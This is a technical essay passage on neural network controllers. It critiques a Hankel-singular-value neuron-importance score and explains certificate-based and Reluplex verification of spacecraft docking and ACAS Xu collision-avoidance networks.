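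In *Balanced Realization*, Frazzoli (2011) explains W_C and W_O in terms of energy, the sum of a signal's squared values. The inverse of W_C gives the energy needed to drive the system to a given state, and W_O gives the energy of the output that follows from that state. The Hankel singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_C·W_O, measure how strongly past inputs affect future outputs through each of several independent combinations of state variables.

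An engineer can simplify a stable linear system by removing the combinations of states with the smallest Hankel singular values. The resulting error is at most twice the sum of the values removed, which is why engineers treat a small value as a sign that a combination is unimportant.

### Moon's importance score

Moon's procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an input, run the network, and stack the values of all the hidden neurons into one list, h.
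2. Calculate how a small change in the input changes the neurons (δh = Bδx) and how a small change in the neurons changes the output (δy = Cδh).
3. Treat this as a linear system without memory, so that A = 0. The Gramians shrink to W_C = BBᵀ and W_O = CᵀC.
4. Find the eigenvalues λᵢ of W_C·W_O and the matching eigenvectors vᵢ, scaled to length 1. Moon calls each pair of σᵢ = √λᵢ and vᵢ an internal mode.
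5. Give neuron j the score Imp(j) = Σᵢ σᵢvᵢⱼ². A variant raises σᵢ to a higher power.

The diagonal entries of W_C measure how easily the input excites each neuron, and those of W_O measure how strongly each neuron moves the output.

The first example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. At x = 0.5, B is approximately (0.740, −0.238, 0.464, 0.073) and C is (0, 0, 0.689, −0.438). The only nonzero Hankel singular value is 0.288. The last column of the table isn't in Moon's paper but follows from the weights given there. It shows the network's slope when one neuron stays fixed at its current value while the input changes. With no neuron fixed, the slope is 0.288.

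| Neuron | Controllability | Observability | Moon's score | Slope with this neuron fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.548 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.088 |
| Layer 1, second | 0.056 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.215 | 0.474 | 0.075 | −0.032 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.005 | 0.192 | 0.002 | 0.320 |

Moon concludes that the first neuron of layer 1 dominates and that the second neuron of layer 2 is almost irrelevant.

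### What the score measures

With one input and one output, B is a single column, C is a single row, and CB is an ordinary number. Multiplying W_C·W_O by B gives:

BBᵀCᵀC · B = (CB)² · B

So B is an eigenvector with eigenvalue (CB)², and all the other eigenvalues are zero. By the chain rule, CB is the slope of the network's output with respect to its input. Here it is 0.689 × 0.464 − 0.438 × 0.073 = 0.288, the value Moon reports. The Hankel singular value is therefore the size of the network's gradient, which any machine-learning library can compute without Gramians.

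Moon's scores rank the neurons by controllability alone, although they are meant to combine it with observability, because the order depends only on B. Squaring B's entries and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives shares of about 0.66, 0.07, 0.26 and 0.01, and multiplying these by 0.288 reproduces the scores. The output weights, C, affect only this common factor, so changing them cannot change the order of the neurons as long as CB isn't zero.

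In the table, fixing the top-ranked neuron leaves the network with a slope of 0.088. Fixing the first neuron of layer 2 does more damage, because the output then moves slightly in the wrong direction. The second neuron of layer 1 has about a tenth of the top score, yet accounts for 31% of the slope.

Another problem is that C includes only direct connections to the output, so every neuron in layer 1 has an observability of zero. Moon's weights imply that these two neurons do affect the output through layer 2, by about 0.27 and −0.37 per unit of change. In the textbook theory, an engineer can remove an unobservable part of a system without changing its response to inputs, but here the neuron with the highest score has an observability of zero.

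With several inputs and outputs, C has a little more influence because it helps determine which combination of inputs matters most. The leading mode then shows how strongly each neuron responds to that combination. The number of modes can't exceed the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller, so a controller whose only output is a steering angle has at most one mode even if it has a million neurons. Moon nevertheless treats the small number of modes as a finding about how the network works inside.

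### Changing the units changes the ranking

If the first neuron of layer 2 produces twice its usual output and the weight that follows it is half as large, the network computes the same function and the Hankel singular value is still 0.288. But the neuron's entry in B doubles, so its share of the score rises from 26% to 59%, while the share of the neuron that previously ranked highest drops from 66% to 37%.

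Stanford's lecture slides *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001) state that the Gramians depend on the coordinates chosen for the state but the Hankel singular values do not. Moon's score uses the entries of the eigenvectors of W_C·W_O, which also depend on the coordinates.

Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, can be rescaled this way by changing only their weights. GELU, a smooth alternative used in Moon's second example, would need a multiplier added after the unit. The objection is therefore somewhat weaker for GELU, because the activation function sets a natural scale.

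Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested the effect on a related method that removes the neurons whose activity varies least. After random rescaling of ReLU networks, the sets of neurons the method kept overlapped about as much as random sets would. Scoring each neuron by its variance times the squared size of its outgoing weights kept exactly the same neurons, because the scale factors cancelled. Rescaling also doesn't affect the slopes in the last column of the table.

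### A different input, different neurons

The network in Moon's second example has two inputs, two layers of three GELU neurons each, and two outputs. At the input (0.3, −0.2), the first neuron of layer 1 has about 62% of the total score and the first neuron of layer 2 has 21%. Moon then moves the input to (−2, −2), where many neurons are saturated, meaning they hardly respond to small changes. The paper reports that the largest Hankel singular value falls from 0.198 to 0.060 and that the leading mode shifts toward the less saturated neurons. It doesn't give the new mode or scores.

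The numbers printed for the second input do not follow from the printed weights. The paper gives layer 1 controllabilities of 0.110, 0.030 and 0.018, which would leave the first neuron well ahead of the other two. The weights give about 0.002, 0.001 and 0.016, and a largest Hankel singular value of about 0.033. The third neuron of layer 1 then has roughly two-thirds of the total score, followed by the third neuron of layer 2 with about 17%. The dominant neurons do change, as Moon says, and the change is larger than the printed numbers suggest.

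Saturation explains this only partly. GELU has a shallow dip that bottoms out near −0.75, where its slope is zero. The first neuron receives −0.9, near the bottom, and hardly responds. The third receives −1.6 and responds more, even though −1.6 is further below zero. An engineer who labelled the first neuron "important" after testing one input would have to remove the label for another input.

One remedy is to average over many inputs. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, did this for image classifiers, and also counted each layer's indirect influence on the output. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, they estimated that 277 directions were enough to describe the activity of 1,024 hidden neurons. Restricting the activity to those directions reduced accuracy only from 96.6%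 to 96.0%. But when they cut the network down to 277 neurons without retraining, accuracy fell to 34.5%. A direction is usually a mixture of many neurons, so finding a few important directions doesn't identify a few important neurons. They also note that their averages give no worst-case guarantee, and that the method may miss directions that matter only for unfamiliar inputs.

The tools fit better when a network has memory. State-space models process a sequence through linear recurrences much like the equations for x(k+1) and y(k), so A is not zero. In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) train such layers to have many small Hankel singular values and then remove the corresponding states. The classical error bound applies to each layer they reduce, whereas Moon's score provides no such bound for a neuron.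 If the network were a controller, engineers would still have to work out how that error affects the plant.

### Adding the plant

Moon's analysis omits the plant and discards information that a closed loop depends on. On the toy plant, the controller u = −0.5x is safe, while u = 0.5x multiplies the state by 1.5 at every step and soon reaches a bad state. Both have a Hankel singular value of 0.5, because squaring CB removes its sign. If the two controllers are networks that differ only in the sign of their output weights, every neuron gets the same score in both.

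The method also measures changes in the output rather than its value. The faulty controller described earlier follows u = −0.5x except around x = 0.5, where it outputs a constant 1.2. The slope there is zero, so every neuron gets a score of zero, even though this output sends the system into a bad state.

Showing that the plant is controllable does not show that the controller will avoid bad states either. Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, trained a network to model an electrical circuit and found that the model was controllable and observable near the trajectories they tested. They warn that such a result is local. Even if a plant is controllable everywhere, so that suitable inputs always exist, the controller may not choose them. The toy plant can go from any state to any other in one step, but the controller u = 4 − 3x still sends it from 1 to the bad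 state 2.

Linearisation becomes much more informative once it includes the plant. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, studied networks that fly a simulated quadcopter to a hovering position. For a plant dx/dt = f(x, u) with a network N as controller, small deviations from hovering follow the matrix

∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂N/∂x)

Here ∂N/∂x is the network's gradient, which is Moon's CB with the sign kept. If every eigenvalue of the whole matrix has a negative real part, small deviations die out. All 27 networks the team trained met this condition.

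Izzo and colleagues also calculated how late the network's commands could arrive before hovering became unstable. The limits ranged from 0.022 to 0.140 seconds. Networks with a single hidden layer tolerated the longest delays but imitated the optimal control least accurately. An engineer could use these limits to choose a flight computer, and calculating them did not require knowing what any individual neuron does.

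These results hold only near hovering, and the eigenvalues don't show how near the quadcopter has to be. For one four-metre manoeuvre, the team used a seventh-order polynomial approximation to estimate that the quadcopter would still reach its target if the starting state changed by up to about 0.1. This is a numerical estimate because the calculation cuts off both the polynomial and the flight time.

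The faulty toy controller would also pass the local test, because it is identical to u = −0.5x near zero. Ruling out bad runs that start further away requires an argument that covers every permitted starting state, such as a certificate that holds over a whole region.

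## Spacecraft docking: proving that a controller is safe and reaches its goal

Mandal and colleagues produced certificates of this kind for neural networks that dock one simulated spacecraft with another. In their largest result, the spacecraft provably reaches its target from every starting position in a square 22 metres wide, without entering an unsafe state. The proof includes no explanation of what any neuron does, so it is a good test case for the verification-centred definition of interpretability.

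### Who holds the verification-centred definition

Verification researchers mostly leave the definition of interpretability as verifiability implicit. They often begin their papers by complaining that neural networks are opaque, then offer a proof as the answer. Mandal and colleagues write that the "black box" nature of trained controllers limits their use where safety is critical, and propose certificates as a remedy. A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), lists questions that this opacity makes hard to answer, such as whether a spacecraft will always reach its destination. A proof of liveness answers that question, but an explanation of the neurons might not. Neither paper, however, defines interpretability as verifiability.

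The Vienna researchers who worked on both liquid networks and verification have stated views that differ from this definition. Grosu's *ResNets, NeuralODEs and CT-RNNs are Particular Neural Regulatory Networks* (2020) argues that worm-inspired networks need far fewer parameters than other networks for the same task. He calls the result "very small and therefore understandable", because people can explain it through familiar wiring patterns such as activation and mutual exclusion. Hasani, his doctoral student, counted stability guarantees as one source of trust within a broader definition. Lechner's *Learning verifiable representations* (2022) presents a method that learns a certificate of safety over unlimited time, but its title uses the word "verifiable" rather than "interpretable".

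*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines interpretability as presenting a single decision in a way that people can easily understand. It lists interpretability with fairness and privacy, separately from reliability.

The verification-centred definition therefore has no obvious author, and its defence has to come from what the proofs achieve.

### What a certificate has to satisfy

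A certificate for a reach-while-avoid task is a function V that assigns a number to every state of the plant. As before, f is the plant and π is the controller. Mandal and colleagues require that, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

- **Start:** V(x) ≤ β for every permitted starting state x.
- **Descent:** V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.
- **Separation:** V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.

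A run starts with V at or below β, and every step lowers V until the run reaches the goal, so V stays at or below β. In unsafe states V is at least α, which is higher than β, so the run can't enter one. This is an invariance argument, and a function used only for this purpose is called a barrier function.

Each step also lowers V by at least ε. If V can never go below some number m, the run reaches the goal in at most (β − m)/ε steps. This is a well-foundedness argument, which is what Lyapunov functions are traditionally used for.

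For the toy plant under u = −0.5x, V = |x| is a certificate with β = 1, α = 1.5 and ε = 0.05. V starts at 1, can't be negative, and falls by at least 0.05 per step until the run reaches the goal, so the run takes at most 1/0.05 = 20 steps. It needs only 4, because V usually falls faster than this minimum. The first step alone lowers it by 0.5.

A better certificate would count the steps remaining. Suppose a controller reaches the goal safely from every permitted start within N steps. Let V(x) be the number of steps remaining from state x if that number is at most N and the rest of the run is safe, and N + 1 otherwise. This function meets all three conditions with β = N, α = N + 1 and ε = 1. Every such controller therefore has a certificate, but the difficulty is finding one that a computer can write down and check.

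The three conditions guarantee safety only until the system reaches the goal, because they require the certificate to decrease only outside it. Take a toy controller that outputs −0.5x outside the goal and 2 inside it. It has the same certificate, V = |x|, but one step after reaching 0.0625 the state jumps to 2.0625, which is unsafe. The paper's formal definition of the task rules out unsafe states at all times, including after arrival. This gap matters little in docking, where the manoeuvre ends once the spacecraft are together, but a car that has to stay in its parking space would need an extra condition.

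### Training, searching for counterexamples and retraining

Engineers have traditionally found certificates through physical insight, or with algorithms that work only for certain kinds of equations. Mandal and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as V:

1. Train a first version of the controller by reinforcement learning.
2. Train the controller and the certificate together on sampled states. The training adds a penalty whenever a starting state has a value above β, or whenever V does not fall enough in one step. Continue until the total penalty is zero.
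3. Use Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, to search all the states in the region for one that breaks a condition.
4. If Marabou finds such a state, add samples from around it to the training data and go back to step 2. If Marabou proves that there is none, stop.

The penalty in step 2 is computed only at sampled states, so a penalty of zero does not guarantee that the controller is safe and reaches its goal. The guarantee comes from Marabou's search, which covers the infinitely many states between the samples.

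The team retrains the controller in this loop until it can be verified, so the final proof doesn't cover the controller that reinforcement learning first produced. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the method less useful to a regulator who receives a finished controller and wants to know whether it is safe.

Training can also satisfy the descent condition in a useless way. The condition applies only where V is at most β, so it has almost no effect if the network assigns higher values almost everywhere. The start condition discourages this, but only if the training data contain enough starting states.

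The team added what it calls a filter, a few lines of ordinary code that check whether a state is in the goal or the unsafe region. If it is, the code returns a fixed value for V, which in the experiments was −10 for the goal and 1.2 for the unsafe region. The network computes V for all other states. The separation condition then holds automatically, and descent is easier to learn because the goal has a low value from the start.

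Sun and Shoukry's training method instead adjusts the network's weights so that the controller always meets its safety requirement. Liveness still depends on how well training goes, so it needs a separate check. If the check fails, the controller's modular design may let them retrain only some of its parts.

### The docking experiments

In the docking task, a "deputy" spacecraft has to reach a "chief" spacecraft at the centre of the coordinate system. The state consists of the deputy's position (x, y) and its velocity. The deputy has a mass m of 12 kg, and its thrusters can push with up to 1 newton in each direction. Dots stand for rates of change, and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the chief orbits:

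ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fₓ/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + Fᵧ/m

The terms with n describe the effects of the orbit. At the distances in the experiments and at permitted speeds, the thrusters can accelerate the deputy more than 150 times as strongly as these effects do. The deputy therefore moves almost as if only its thrusters acted on it, which makes the plant fairly simple.

The deputy's speed must not exceed 0.2 + 2·n·d metres per second, where d is its distance from the chief in metres. At 10 metres, the limit is about 0.22 metres per second. The original task counts the deputy as docked within a circle 1 metre across. The simplified task uses a square with 0.7-metre sides that fits inside this circle, and replaces the curved speed limit with slightly stricter straight-line limits. Both changes make the requirements harder to meet, so a proof for the simplified task also holds for the original one.

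Before using certificates, the team trained networks of several sizes by reinforcement learning alone and simulated 4,000 runs with each. The deputy started at rest, up to 10 metres away in each coordinate.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Safe runs | Runs that docked | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
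| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

The smallest network was safe but rarely docked, like the toy controller u = 0. All the others docked in at least 99% of runs, but their safety varied widely and did not improve steadily with size. Simulation alone can't show that the networks with perfect scores never fail, because even with no failures in 4,000 random runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,300.

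For the proofs, the team chose a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two hidden layers of 30. It made five attempts for each starting region and allowed each training loop 12 hours. Without the filter, only one of 25 attempts succeeded, and it covered starting positions within 1 metre of the chief in each coordinate. With the filter, the method succeeded for starting regions of up to 3 metres but failed at 4 and 5.

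To handle a larger starting region, the team linked several controllers in a chain. The innermost controller brings the deputy from a small region to the chief. The next one starts from a larger region and only has to bring the deputy to a state where the inner controller's certificate is at or below β. A simple switching rule then gives control to the inner controller. Each controller finishes in a finite number of steps, so the deputy also reaches the chief in a finite number of steps.

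| Start within | Controllers | Fastest total time | Average total time | Successful attempts at the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 m | 1 | 1.2 hours | 1.9 hours | 5 of 5 |
| ±3 m | 1 | 1.0 hours | 1.8 hours | 2 of 5 |
| ±5 m | 2 | 1.8 hours | 3.0 hours | 5 of 5 |
| ±7 m | 3 | 2.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 5 of 5 |
| ±9 m | 4 | 3.6 hours | 4.4 hours | 5 of 5 |
| ±11 m | 5 | 5.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

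These times count only the fastest of the five attempts at every stage before the last, so the total amount of computing was much larger. The longest chain began with the ±3 metre controller, for which three of the five attempts had failed.

The liveness proofs also give only a weak bound on docking time. Training aimed for V to fall by 10⁻⁴ per step, but the conditions that Marabou checked require a fall of only ε = 10⁻⁷. If the values of V outside the goal span one unit, the certificate guarantees docking within ten million steps, or almost four months at one step per second. In simulation, most of the controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. An operator with limited fuel would want a tighter bound.

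In the original benchmark, the deputy could start up to 150 metres from the chief. The ±11 metre square covers about 0.7% of the area within that distance. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an overview of an American programme that worked with the Stanford researchers, calls the docking proof a state-of-the-art achievement. It also says the work shows the limits of current methods, which can handle only systems with few inputs and outputs and relatively simple dynamics. The programme's other approach was to leave the network unverified and have a separate system assure safety during flight.

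### Looking several steps ahead

The value of a standard certificate has to fall at every step. With k-induction, researchers can use a simpler measure of progress that may rise temporarily, as long as it falls below its starting value within k steps.

To prove a safety property by k-induction, the verifier first shows that no run reaches a bad state in its first k steps. It then shows that any k consecutive good states are followed by another good state. Together these cover runs of any length, although the verifier never has to follow more than k steps at once. For liveness, it can instead show that the distance to the goal shrinks by some minimum amount within every k steps.

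For example, suppose a controller for the toy plant turns a positive state x into −1.2x and a negative state x into −0.5x. The run from 1 is 1, −1.2, 0.6, −0.72, 0.36 and so on. The distance |x| isn't a certificate, because it increases at every other step. But it shrinks by 40% over every two steps, which is enough to prove that the run reaches the goal. The function V that equals x for positive states and 0.7|x| for negative ones falls at every step, so it is a certificate, though it is less obvious than |x|. With k-induction, the computer examines more steps so that nobody has to find V.

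Mandal, Newell and colleagues used k-induction to verify that a docking controller reaches its goal. They changed the training to make the proof easier:

- The deputy started no more than 5 metres from the chief, instead of 150.
- The network no longer received its current speed and the speed limit as separate inputs, because these seemed to encourage irregular paths.
- The reward measured distance as |x| + |y|, which matched the quantity used in the induction.
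- Each hidden layer had 20 neurons instead of 256, and all of them were piecewise linear.

The certificate paper described induction as difficult for this task because the deputy often follows irregular spirals. The companion paper's success suggests that the difficulty lay partly in how earlier controllers were trained. Some of the changes would also help someone understand the controller, since it has fewer inputs and far fewer neurons. Other methods, which estimate all the states the spacecraft could reach, failed on the same task.

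### Newer verification tools

Verification software has become more general since then. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, for control problems. The user combines the controller, the plant and the certificate into one expression F(x), and the program tries to prove that F(x) is positive for every x in a box.

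It does this by replacing each curved or bent operation with two straight lines, one that never goes above it and one that never goes below it. For a ReLU unit whose input z lies between −1 and 1, the line 0.5z + 0.5 is never below the output and the line 0.5z is never above it. The program works back from the output to the input, combining these lines into a single linear lower bound for F. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate. If that minimum is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in two and tries again on each half, where the lines fit more closely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

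Linear bounds help because they keep track of terms that depend on the same quantity. To show that |x| decreases under the controller u = −0.5x for x between 0.1 and 1, one has to prove that x − 0.5x is positive. A cruder method treats the two terms as independent, so it subtracts the largest value of 0.5x (0.5) from the smallest value of x (0.1) and gets −0.4. Because this bound is negative, the method can't complete the proof without cutting the range into at least four pieces. A linear bound combines the terms into 0.5x, which is at least 0.05 over the whole range.

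A box is an awkward shape for stability proofs. Runs that start near a corner may leave the box even if the controller works well everywhere else, so requiring V to fall throughout the box can make a good certificate fail. Li and colleagues avoid this by checking that every state x in the box meets at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, where ρ is a chosen threshold.
- The next state is also in the box, and its value is at most (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a positive number.

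If V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, every run that starts in the box with V below ρ converges to the target. Here V falls in proportion to its value, which gives a much better deadline than a fixed decrease. In the toy example, κ = 0.5, so V is at most 0.5ᵏ after k steps. This bound drops below 0.1 at step 4, when the run reaches the goal.

The program can handle sines, products and smooth activation functions, so neither the plant nor the networks have to be piecewise linear. It first looks for a counterexample and then tries to find a proof. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

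### Can a certificate be easier to read?

The docking certificate has 60 hidden neurons and the controller has 40, so the method adds a network that is harder to understand than the one it certifies. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) argues that a neural certificate is a black box too, and searches for a formula instead. *SLyM* (2026) has a language model propose the formula's terms while an optimiser calculates their coefficients, much as Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues did for controllers. SLyM outperformed the neural and algebraic methods it was compared with.

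Under the verification-centred definition, it doesn't matter that nobody can read V, because a program checks the conditions. But a readable V can show an engineer why the controller works. Anyone who sees that |x| halves at each step understands why the toy plant is safe, and can work out what would happen if the controller were a little weaker. Short formulas can also make verification easier.

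### The case for counting proof as interpretability

The best argument for the definition is that a passenger can be hurt or killed by what the vehicle does, and only indirectly by how the network chose its action. A certificate describes the vehicle's behaviour from every permitted starting state, while an attention map or a plot of a neuron's activity describes the network only at the times it was recorded.

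Hasani argued that interpretability could help with safety analysis because nobody can assess a network's output for all possible inputs. This is a standard reason for wanting explanations. For the docking controller, however, Marabou covered all the inputs in the region. Such a proof removes this particular need for explanations in small systems, though explanations can still be useful.

Rudin's objection to approximate explanations doesn't apply either, because a verifier works with the network's own weights. Its approximations, such as the straight-line bounds in α,β-CROWN, can make a true statement harder to prove but can't make a false one look true. Rounding errors and bugs in the verifier could still produce a wrong result, but they don't come from simplifying the controller.

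Under this definition, the verdict also doesn't depend on the audience. Paleja and colleagues had to test by experiment whether people could work with a decision tree, and different participants might have done better or worse. Two engineers who check the same certificate against the same equations should get the same result. If the check fails and produces a counterexample, they also have a specific state to simulate and examine.

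Critics can accept all of this and still ask why anyone would call it interpretability when "verified" is already a clear word. If the two words meant the same thing, it would be hard to describe a controller that someone has verified but nobody understands, such as the docking controller. A defender could reply that people call a controller opaque because they can't answer questions about it, and that a proof lets them answer the most important ones.

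That reply works only for questions someone has thought to ask. Verification starts from a formal statement of the problem and can't reveal what that statement leaves out. Such gaps were Doshi-Velez and Kim's main reason for wanting explanations. The definition is therefore most convincing where engineers know what could go wrong and can write it down, as with collisions and speed limits, and much less convincing for driving in a city.

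### Two neurons that cancel

Suppose an engineer adds two identical neurons to the docking controller's last hidden layer and connects them to the outputs with equal and opposite weights. Their contributions always cancel, so the controller produces the same thrust in every state, the spacecraft follows the same paths, and the certificate remains valid. Adding a million such pairs would make the network far harder for a person to read without invalidating anything proved about its closed loop.

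Any definition based only on closed-loop behaviour must therefore treat the two networks alike. People who define interpretability in terms of explanation will see this as a serious fault, because such a definition leaves out what they want to understand.

A defender can see it as an advantage that the proof depends only on the controller's behaviour. The spacecraft responds only to the thrust, so two controllers that always command the same thrust are equally safe. Definitions that depend on the internals can still rate two such controllers differently. For example, Moon's ranking of neurons depends on the choice of units, and Wang and colleagues' published formula appears to reward duplicate neurons.

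The network's internals still matter when someone wants to change the controller or use it in new conditions. Two networks can agree throughout the verified region and differ completely outside it. The certificate can't show which would behave sensibly there, but looking at the neurons might offer a clue.

In practice, verification also depends on the network's internals more than the definition suggests. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN has to bound each of the two neurons. If their inputs range from −1 to 1 and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1, the lower line for one is 0.5z and the upper line for the other is 0.5z + 0.5. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound of −0.5 on their total, which is actually zero. Every added pair loosens the bound in this way until the verifier has cut the box into small enough pieces. With enough pairs, the verifier could run out of time on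 a controller that it had verified before the pairs were added.

This shows that the definition is ambiguous. If "can be verified" means that a proof exists, the extra neurons make no difference. If it means that somebody can find the proof with the available tools, a network with extra neurons may be less interpretable than one without them, much as it would be for a human reader.

### Proofs hold within stated bounds

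The docking proof covers a spacecraft that moves in two dimensions and whose controller always receives its exact position and velocity. It does not account for a real spacecraft's rotation, sensor errors or possible thruster failures. It also leaves out fuel use, since neither the goal nor the unsafe region depends on it.

Researchers can build some of these uncertainties into the model. Li and colleagues give a condition for systems with an unknown disturbance of limited size. On the toy plant, a disturbance can prevent the system from reaching its goal even though it stays safe. Suppose the disturbance pushes the state by up to 0.3 at each step, in either direction. Under u = −0.5x, a state with |x| at most 1 moves to one with |x| at most 0.8, so the system is still safe. But if the push is always +0.3, the run from 1 goes to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, and levels off at 0.6 without ever reaching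 the goal. This failure would not show up in a liveness proof for the undisturbed plant.

Whether a closed loop ever reaches a given set of states is undecidable in general, so no program can answer the question correctly for every neural controller and plant. One way to see this is to build a computer out of a closed loop.

A counter machine is a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another instruction if a counter is zero. It can still run any computer program, if the program is suitably encoded. Its state consists of three numbers, the current instruction's number and the values of the two counters.

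A network of ReLU units can calculate the counter machine's next three numbers from the current three. For instance, one unit can test whether the counter a is zero, because ReLU(1 − a) equals 1 if a is zero and 0 if a is any larger whole number. If the plant moves to whatever state the controller outputs, the closed loop runs the counter machine's program and reaches the "stop" instruction only if that program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether programs stop, so no general method can decide which states such closed loops will reach.

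The argument relies on counters that can grow without limit. A real flight computer stores numbers with finite precision and has finitely many states, so a program could in principle check them all. But four 32-bit numbers give about 3 × 10³⁸ states, which is too many to check in practice. Teuber and colleagues likewise say that safety over unlimited time is hard to prove partly because neural networks and differential equations are intractable.

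A particular controller can be verified despite undecidability, as the docking results show. But undecidability means that a loop of training and checking may never finish, and that "unknown" has to remain a possible result. A controller with an unknown result may still be safe, even though nobody has found a proof.

The definition therefore needs a clause such as "within these bounds". A claim that a controller is interpretable in this sense should state the plant model, the starting states, the exact safety and liveness properties, and the tool that checked them. It should also rest on a completed proof, because if a possible proof were enough, a controller's status would depend on how long its owners were willing to run the verifier.

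## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs about a network and proofs about a flight

Aircraft collision avoidance shows how much depends on those bounds, because engineers have verified similar networks both with and without a model of the flight. The best-known networks come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises the remote pilots of unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, a newer alternative to TCAS, the collision avoidance system that all large commercial aircraft must carry.

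### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu was originally a lookup table. Engineers divided the possible encounters into a grid, and an algorithm scored every piece of advice at every grid point, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in less than 3 megabytes.

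Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The system chooses one of 45 networks based on two further quantities, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLU units spread across six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

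### How Reluplex checks a property

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified open-loop properties of these networks. Their program, also called Reluplex, looks for an input that violates the property. Each ReLU unit is either active (positive input) or inactive (output zero). If the program knew the state of every unit, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the standard simplex method solves efficiently. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex puts off choosing between them:

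1. Treat the input and output of each ReLU unit as two separate variables, and allow them to disagree for now.
2. Use the simplex method to find values that satisfy all the linear equations and limits.
3. Pick a unit whose output does not match its input and correct one of the two. Then repair any limits that this breaks.
4. If the same unit has needed five corrections, split the problem into one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive.
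5. In each case, work out tighter limits for the other variables. These often determine the states of other units.

If all the units eventually match, the program has found a counterexample. If every case leads to a contradiction, the property holds.

For example, suppose a network with two ReLU units computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to prove that its output never reaches 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit can output up to 1, so their separate limits only show that the total is at most 2. Reluplex can split on whether the first unit is active. If it is, x is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and the total is x, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, the total is −x, which is also at most 1. This one split settles both units, and in the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the rest.

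### Why the problem is NP-complete

Reluplex can still take extremely long in the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed this by translating a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The translation uses 1 for true and 0 for false:

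- "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
- A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- The network adds up the values of y. With n clauses, the sum is n only if every clause is true.

The network can therefore output n exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows of such a method. The network question is also in NP, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

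The translation has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The expression the paper adds to do this, as printed, also allows 0.5. The proof is easy to repair by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal zero for every input x, since that expression is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere in between.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on nearly all of them.

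| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
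| If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 1 each | both proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
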